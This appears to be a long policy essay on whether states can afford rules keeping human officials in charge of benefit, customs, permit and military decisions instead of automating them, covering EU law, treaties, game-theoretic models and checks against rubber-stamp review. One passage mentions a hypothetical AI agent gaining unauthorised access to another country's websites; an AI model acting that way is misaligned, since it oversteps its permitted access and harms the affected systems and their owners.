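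The efficiency plans that departments published with the 2025 spending review matter more. They aim to save £14 billion a year by 2028–29, a figure that covers all efficiency savings and doesn't separate out those from AI. The Office for Budget Responsibility treats the plans as a risk because some past efficiency programmes saved less than expected.

If, for illustration, AI accounted for a quarter of the £14 billion and a reversal cancelled that entire share, the gap would be £3.5 billion, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. If AI accounted for nearly all of the £14 billion, the gap would use up almost the whole £15 billion margin. Either way, departments have fixed cash budgets, so they would first have to make people wait longer or cut something else. Borrowing would rise only if the Treasury gave them more money.

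The OBR's forecast does assume that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the whole economy by the medium term, though the OBR calls the size and timing highly uncertain. It has estimated that if productivity growth were 0.5 points lower than forecast, borrowing would be about £40 billion higher by 2030–31. In proportion, losing AI's whole contribution would add about £16 billion. Britain could lose that contribution if it banned AI in private firms, but returning benefit claims to officials would affect only a small part of the economy.

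Investors who trust the OBR's forecast also rely on these assumptions, even if they have never thought about automated casework. A government that wants to keep a reversal affordable could wait until departments have made their AI savings before spending the money elsewhere. It could also publish those savings separately, so that voters would know how much money a reversal would have to replace.

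## Whether a large market can protect human-decision rules

Rivals, investors and lenders can make it more expensive for a country to keep human officials. But a country with a large enough market can also put pressure on others, because foreign companies have to follow its rules to sell there. If those companies then follow the same rules everywhere, being strict no longer puts the first country at much of a disadvantage. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this process its name and described how European Union rules on subjects from privacy to the environment had taken hold abroad.

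A requirement that officials decide benefit claims probably won't spread through market access, because it applies to government offices, which don't need access to anyone else's market.

### Bradford's five conditions

The Brussels effect does not require a treaty or the threat of sanctions. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a summary of Bradford's article, explains that companies wanting to trade with the EU must choose between using one set of standards everywhere and several. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to update manufacturers on new EU legislation.

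Bradford sets five conditions. The market has to be large, and its government needs the institutions to enforce rules and the political will to make strict ones. The rules have to apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Companies also have to find it better to follow the strict rule everywhere than to split their production by market. Rules for toys meet these conditions much better than rules for benefit claims do.

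| Condition | Safety rules for toys | A requirement that officials decide benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | The EU has about 450 million consumers | Foreign benefits offices sell nothing in the EU |
| Capacity to enforce | Inspectors can take unsafe toys off the shelves | EU authorities can't inspect foreign offices |
| Strict rules | EU rules are stricter than those of many other countries | EU law still lets machines decide many claims |
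| Targets that can't easily move | European children stay in Europe wherever the factory goes | Claimants and offices both stay where they are |
| Production that firms don't split | One design for every market is often cheaper | Each country runs its own offices |

A Vietnamese toy maker that ignores EU safety rules loses its European sales. If the EU required its members to have a human official decide every disability claim, a Vietnamese benefits office would lose nothing by ignoring that rule, because it doesn't sell anything in Europe.

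Bradford's condition about movement excludes rules on capital, which can leave. Most claimants can't, but this only helps the requirement survive at home.

The EU hasn't finished building its capacity to enforce its AI rules either. In a 2026 report, the European Commission noted that member states were still designating the responsible national authorities.

### What European law requires of officials

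Europe's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. According to National Law Review, it prohibits fully automated decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, unless the person consents or another exception applies. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect.

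The exception that matters most for public offices covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government that wants to automate a decision can therefore often pass the necessary law itself. Germany, for example, has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions since 2017, where a specific law permits them and the office has no discretion.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this wording has long worried people. If clicking "confirm" counts as human involvement, an office can avoid the prohibition by having an official spend a few seconds on each decision.

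The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

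The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons reports. The court left a German court to decide whether a national exemption covered credit scoring. But it also ruled that national law may not settle in advance the balance between the people and companies involved, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*.

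Public offices could face the same problem. If a benefits agency buys fraud scores from a contractor and its officials depart from two in every 1,000, a claimant could plausibly argue that the scores are the real decisions. The argument would be much weaker if the officials departed from 200 in every 1,000. The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so courts might treat an agency's own software differently.

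The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override a result or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

The high-risk list includes systems used to assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, it also includes police tools for assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. The European Commission lists four more uses in migration, asylum and border control.

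High-risk systems are still legal. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* is a system that checks a claimant's data against other databases and then generates the eligibility decision. A chatbot that gives a caseworker legal advice on a particular claim also counts as high-risk, while software that only summarises medical reports for the caseworker to review is exempt.

The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 does not require an official to decide a pension claim from the file, so a country that wanted this would have to write its own rule.

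### How far the rules have spread

European rules could still affect foreign agencies through the software they buy. A supplier that has to build an override button for its European customers will probably include it everywhere, because maintaining a second version costs money. But a foreign agency doesn't have to employ anyone to use the button. If human approval is an optional setting, the agency can switch it off and save the cost of the checks.

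*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted, before the AI Act passed, that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably change products and laws in other countries. Those changes could well happen without returning any decisions on claims to human officials.

Data-protection law gives foreign governments a stronger reason to follow Europe. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, which helps those countries' companies. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which criticises this influence, cites a study that found strong signs of European privacy standards in other countries, whose governments wanted market access and political favour.

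But governments that copied European privacy law have often weakened its rules on human decisions. South Korea, whose data protection the EU considers adequate, gave people a right to refuse certain fully automated decisions in 2023, but excluded those made by its administrative authorities. Brazil's 2018 law originally gave people the right to have a person review automated decisions. The government soon removed the requirement that the reviewer be a person, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore it, partly because he thought it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable.

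Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed it in 2025. British law now allows most fully automated decisions, with safeguards such as a right to ask for human intervention. The European Commission still renewed its approval of data transfers to Britain that December, so access to European data evidently doesn't depend on keeping the original prohibition.

Governments may also adopt such rules without any commercial reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement. They may have copied Europe, which has had a rule on automated decisions since 1995, or reached the same idea independently. Canada's federal government has required a person to make the final decision in its highest-impact cases since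 2019, five years before the AI Act became law.

### Draghi's case and the delay of the AI Act

If most foreign governments don't follow Europe in keeping officials in charge, the EU must decide whether to keep such rules alone. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the digital revolution, and that heavy regulation was holding back its technology companies. He cited an estimate that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent relative to American ones.

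Draghi's headline figure is the gap between American and European output, which grew from about 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. Much of this reflects faster population growth in the United States. Per head and adjusted for prices, the gap grew from 31 to 34 percent, which means Europe grew about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly for all reasons combined. Draghi was writing about companies, and his figures are not evidence that Europe fell behind because human officials decide benefit claims.

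But the AI Act covers both companies and public offices, so relaxing it for companies can also loosen the rules for offices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of its "competitiveness compass". The programme aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for all companies and 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*.

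The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems in benefits, policing and migration were due to begin, and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts and toys, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

The regulation attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time, which would have made compliance more expensive. This explanation is fairly convincing. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the Commission first proposed a conditional start date, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original deadline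 practically impossible to meet. The amended Act also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, which would be an odd addition if the EU had simply decided to deregulate.

Lobbying may have contributed too. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions media reports that large American and European technology firms had pressed for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. These figures show who had access to the Commission, but not what it would have done otherwise.

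The influence of foreign rivals is harder to establish. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act regulates too much. She thinks the talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" echoes Draghi, but considers the changes mostly cosmetic. If the United States and China had adopted identical rules, the standards would still have been late, and the EU would probably still have postponed the duties. Rivalry more plausibly explains why the EU was willing to reopen the law.

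For public offices, the delay can be longer than 16 months. Systems meant for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus kept that deadline but gave offices 16 more months to introduce systems that qualify for it. A benefits agency that launches a system in November 2027 now has 33 months to comply, whereas the old timetable would have required compliance from launch.

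The Commission also proposed a separate data law that would weaken Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, another campaign group, linked the plans to the Dutch benefits scandal. The change might have been smaller than it sounds for benefits offices, since governments can already authorise automated decisions by law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft by the member states dropped the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October and that talks will begin once Parliament has its own. Article 22 could therefore still change.

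### Affording a rule without exporting it

A country can afford a human-decision requirement that nobody else copies. Copying only reduces the disadvantage relative to rivals, roughly as follows:

relative penalty = c × (1 − f)

where c is the cost of human administration as a share of output and f is the share of the country's foreign competition that comes from places with the same requirement. Take the middle estimate of the fiscal penalty with the larger payroll, 0.45 percent of GDP. If nobody copies the rule, the country is 0.45 percent behind all its rivals. If f is 60 percent, it is only 0.18 percent behind on average. Its taxpayers still pay the full 0.45 percent, though, because the officials' wages don't fall when a neighbour hires officials too.

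A large market could protect a human-decision rule without persuading other countries to adopt it. EU countries send about 60 percent of their goods exports to one another, so they compete largely among themselves. If the whole EU required officials to decide industrial permits, an investor could no longer avoid the rule by moving from Germany to Estonia. Existing law doesn't give Germany this protection, because Article 22 of the GDPR leaves each member state free to authorise its own automated decisions. Countries without a common legislature would need a treaty to get the same protection.

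A small country can pay for caseworkers about as easily as a large one, because the number of benefit claims, and so the number of officials needed, is roughly proportional to population. Fixed costs are harder for a small country because fewer people share them. If adapting software so that officials make the decisions costs €50 million, that is about 11 cents per person in the EU but €36 per person in Estonia. A supplier might also refuse to redesign its product for a country of 1.4 million people.

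Small open economies are more exposed through trade as well. Exports equal roughly a ninth of output in the United States and three quarters in Estonia. If slower human customs checks acted like a 1 percent tariff on exports, the burden would be about 0.1 percent of output for the United States and 0.75 percent for Estonia. A large economy can also attract companies despite slow government offices because they want its customers, while a small one usually has to offer them something else.

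Switzerland, a small, open economy outside the EU, has chosen a form of protection that takes less staff time. Since 2023 its data-protection law has generally let people who receive a fully automated decision ask for a person to review it. If 3 percent of claimants ask and each review takes an hour, officials would spend an average of less than two minutes per claim. Almost any country could staff that, but software alone would still decide the other 97 percent of claims.

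## Whether states could agree to keep humans deciding

Members of the European Union can write a requirement that humans make decisions into EU law and let their courts enforce it. Other countries would need a treaty, or at least an understanding with their main rivals. Kulveit and colleagues call for such coordination but warn that it may become harder, partly because AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour.

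An agreement is useful only if countries would otherwise automate even though their voters prefer human officials. That depends on what each country gains or loses when another automates.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries of equal size each choose whether to keep human officials in charge or automate. Let n be the value of human administration to a country's voters, minus the officials' wages. Let r be what a country loses to its rival if it alone keeps officials, and g what it gains from its rival if it alone automates. The table shows each country's results in percent of output, compared with both automating.

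| | Rival keeps officials | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps officials** | n | n − r |
| **Country automates** | g | 0 |

If n is negative, voters don't want human officials, given what they would have to give up to keep them, so states have nothing to agree on. Suppose instead that n is 1, and that falling behind hurts at least as much as pulling ahead helps. The country's best choice then depends on r and g.

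| Loss and gain | Both keep officials | It alone keeps them | It alone automates | Both automate | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, g = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | Keeps officials whatever its rival does |
| r = 3, g = 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | Does what it expects its rival to do |
| r = 3, g = 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Automates whatever its rival does |

When r and g are both small, the country needs no agreement, because it keeps its officials whether or not its rival does. It would like its rival to keep officials too.

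When r is large and g is small, a country automates only because it fears being the only one that still has human officials. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so credible information about the other's plans may be enough to sustain one. But the confidence required can be high. With these numbers, a country should keep its officials only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to do the same.

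When r and g are both large, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and get 0 instead of the 1 each would get if neither did. Each would also gain by breaking a promise not to automate, so an agreement has to make cheating unprofitable.

Retaliation could do that. Suppose a cheat gains g every year until its rival notices, after which both countries automate for good. Staying honest pays if

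dᵏ ≥ 1 − n/g

where k is the number of years before the rival notices and d is the weight a government gives to next year's results relative to this year's. With n = 1, g = 2 and d = 0.9, cheating doesn't pay if the rival would notice within about six and a half years. A government that thinks mostly about the next election might have a d of 0.7, and would have to expect discovery in less than two years. None of this works if a cheat can gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices, as it might in war.

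### Telling the cases apart

The fiscal penalty is little help in identifying which game two countries are playing, because officials' wages are the same whatever rivals do and so belong in n. For pensions and disability claims, r and g are probably close to zero. If voters value human casework more than it costs, their government can keep it without other countries' agreement.

For customs and industrial permits, r and g could be large. How countries act while their rivals are still holding back helps distinguish an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. The Emirates set out to automate half of their government before any rival had done so, and their ministers advertise the advantages of going first. That looks more like a large g than fear of being left behind, although the cabinet may also have expected others to move soon.

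Governments' statements about their rivals are much weaker evidence. A government that intends to automate anyway still benefits if its rival holds back, so it has reason to sound cooperative. Its attitude to inspections is better evidence. In an assurance game, a country should want its rival to see that it is keeping its word. But an honest government might also refuse inspections because it doesn't want foreigners looking through its files.

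### The Council of Europe's treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The Council adopted it in May 2024 after two years of negotiations that included the European Union and 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates did not take part in the negotiations.

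The convention covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. Parties must provide adequate oversight of AI systems, and procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects someone's human rights. The official commentary gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard. A country could therefore let software decide every benefit claim and offer a human review to people who object, much as Switzerland does. The convention leaves out national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

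The convention has also spread slowly. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession only in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, and the member states' governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed, the Greek site Newsbeast reported, but signing alone doesn't make a country a party. North Macedonia signed in 2026 and must still compare the convention with its own law before it can ratify. Its justice minister welcomed the flexibility the convention leaves to states, according to Meta.mk. That flexibility makes the convention easier to join, but it also means a member can't infer from another state's membership that officials there make any of the decisions.

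### Weapons talks and the consensus rule

More states have asked for binding limits on autonomous weapons, but the states that matter most have resisted them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the convention's expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements for a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules should be binding. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations.

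The parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, but the parties have not yet agreed on specific prohibitions.

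The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can stop the rest. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had blamed years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia dragged out the talks and the United States didn't support binding rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though jamming gives it a strong reason to want drones that can attack without an operator.

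The willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did, but they withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, citing the threat from Russia. They had kept the ban for years while Russia stayed outside it, so their membership didn't depend on Russia following the same rule. They left because they came to think they could lose more by being the only side without mines. An agreement on human control of weapons could break down the same way even if nobody cheated.

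### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have found it easiest to agree on human control where it does little to weaken their military position. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a person's decision whatever its rival does, and neither country would want a software error to start a nuclear war. An agreement was therefore almost unnecessary, though the statement may still have reassured both sides even without a way to verify compliance.

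In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the AI dialogue. The Greek trade publication InfoCom noted that the White House hadn't said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

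Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's websites. Such a channel could help contain an accident, but it would not reveal whether a Chinese or American official had read a file.

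In November, the dialogue between the US and China came closer to the question of keeping humans in charge of decisions. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to exchange good practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this had nothing to do with competition.

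Bessent may be right about that, since armies take days or weeks to prepare a major operation and involving a person barely delays them. But the understanding apparently doesn't cover decisions where a person's delay could lose an engagement, such as whether to intercept a missile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mention the understanding. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

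On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### A tax that makes undercutting pointless

The closest precedent for limiting competition between states is an agreement on corporate tax. For decades, countries had cut their corporate tax rates to attract companies from one another. In 2021, more than 130 of them agreed at the OECD on a minimum rate of 15 percent for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

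Countries can still set lower rates under the agreement, but other countries can then collect the difference. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. If we ignore an allowance for wages and equipment, the group pays €5 million there and a top-up of €10 million to Germany. If Germany didn't charge the top-up, other countries where the group operates could. The group pays €15 million in any case, so the low rate no longer attracts it. The low-tax country would do better to charge the full 15 percent itself and keep the €10 million that otherwise goes to Germany. Ireland introduced its own top-up in 2024, and the Emirates did so in 2025.

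The top-up turns g from a gain into a loss, even without the consent of the country that undercuts. The weapons talks lack a measure that works without such consent.

The United States then obtained an exception. The Trump administration objected to other countries taxing the profits of American companies, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from top-up taxes charged by third countries, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

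American groups still pay any top-up tax that a low-tax country collects itself, and they owe American tax on foreign profits. But the American tax depends on the average rate they pay across countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent and another €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. Its average rate is 15 percent, slightly above the level at which no further American tax is due. Under the original rules, it would have owed another €10 million on the lightly taxed profits. A low-tax country could therefore save American companies money again by abolishing its own top-up, because the revenue would no longer go to another treasury.

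A treaty on human decisions could end up with a similar exemption, because a large country that can threaten the others may be able to negotiate its way out. A more basic difficulty is that, while Germany can calculate and collect the missing tax, it can't collect the wages that a foreign benefits office saved by automating. It also couldn't easily put a levy on goods from a factory whose permit was issued by an AI system, because nobody could say how much of the price was due to the permit.

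Refusing to recognise automated decisions made abroad might come closer to working. Medicines regulators increasingly rely on each other's approvals, and they could agree to rely only on those that a named official had decided from the evidence. Banks could ask for extra checks on companies that no official had examined before registration. An automated office abroad would then attract less business, whether or not its government had signed an agreement. The countries refusing recognition would also suffer, for example by waiting longer for some medicines, and the country whose decisions they refused might well call the rule a disguised trade barrier.

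### Why a signature proves so little

Even a government that wants to keep humans deciding can find it hard to prove that they do. Its records may show that an official approved each case, but not that she considered it. One danger of military AI listed in Prompt Media is that operators may come to approve a system's recommendations automatically.

There is good evidence that this happens in very different organisations. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023). Cigna disputed that account. In Gaza, Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army says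 its analysts examine targets independently. Poland used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and officials changed the result in fewer than one case in 100.

People don't always defer to machines, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave workers on a child-protection hotline some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call and other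 records, and presumably had time to. So whether human review is more than nominal seems to depend a lot on workload and on what else the official can see.

### What inspectors could count

The most obvious check is time per case, measured by how long each file stays open. But an office can leave a file open for 20 minutes without the official reading it.

Override rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine is wrong. If 5 percent of its outputs are wrong and officials change 1 percent, they correct at most a fifth of the errors. If only half a percent are wrong, the same officials may be doing their job well. Inspectors could test officials more directly by planting, say, 200 wrong outputs in an office's normal work. Officials who review the files might catch 160 of them, while officials who change one output in 100 regardless of its merits would catch about two.

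Staffing is harder to fake than logs, and a foreign government can often estimate it from published budgets. An office that decides 2 million claims a year, at 20 minutes each, needs about 417 officials working 1,600 hours a year. If it employs only 60, they can't be spending more than three minutes on each claim on average. This check only detects understaffing, since officials in a fully staffed office could still decide claims without reading them.

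Time stamps could also provide evidence that officials decided before seeing the system's answer, if the system withholds that answer until they record their own decision. But an official could still get an AI's answer beforehand by pasting the file into a chatbot on her phone.

Checks like these work less well for weapons. The same drone can wait for approval or attack alone depending on its software, and an army could change the setting overnight, so counting drones doesn't show who decides. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armed forces record each human decision to fire and send an international body a short code computed from the record. In a dispute, the forces would have to produce a record that matched the code, so they couldn't rewrite it afterwards. But the record would show only that somebody had pressed the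 button. An army also has little to lose by following the rules in peacetime and changing the setting when a war starts.

In customs and permits, by contrast, a country that cheats has trouble hiding it, because cheating helps only if investors know the country is faster than its rivals. If it starts issuing factory permits within five minutes on Sunday nights, other governments will hear about it from the companies they are losing. It could claim to have hired a night shift, but its payroll would show whether it had.
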